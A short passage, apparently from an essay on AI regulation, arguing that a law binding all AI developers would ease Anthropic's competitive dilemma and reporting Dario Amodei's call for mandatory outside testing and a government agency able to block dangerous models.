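A law that binds her rivals would remove much of this dilemma. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by outside experts and a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's board couldn't repeal such a law, and its competitors would have to obey it too.
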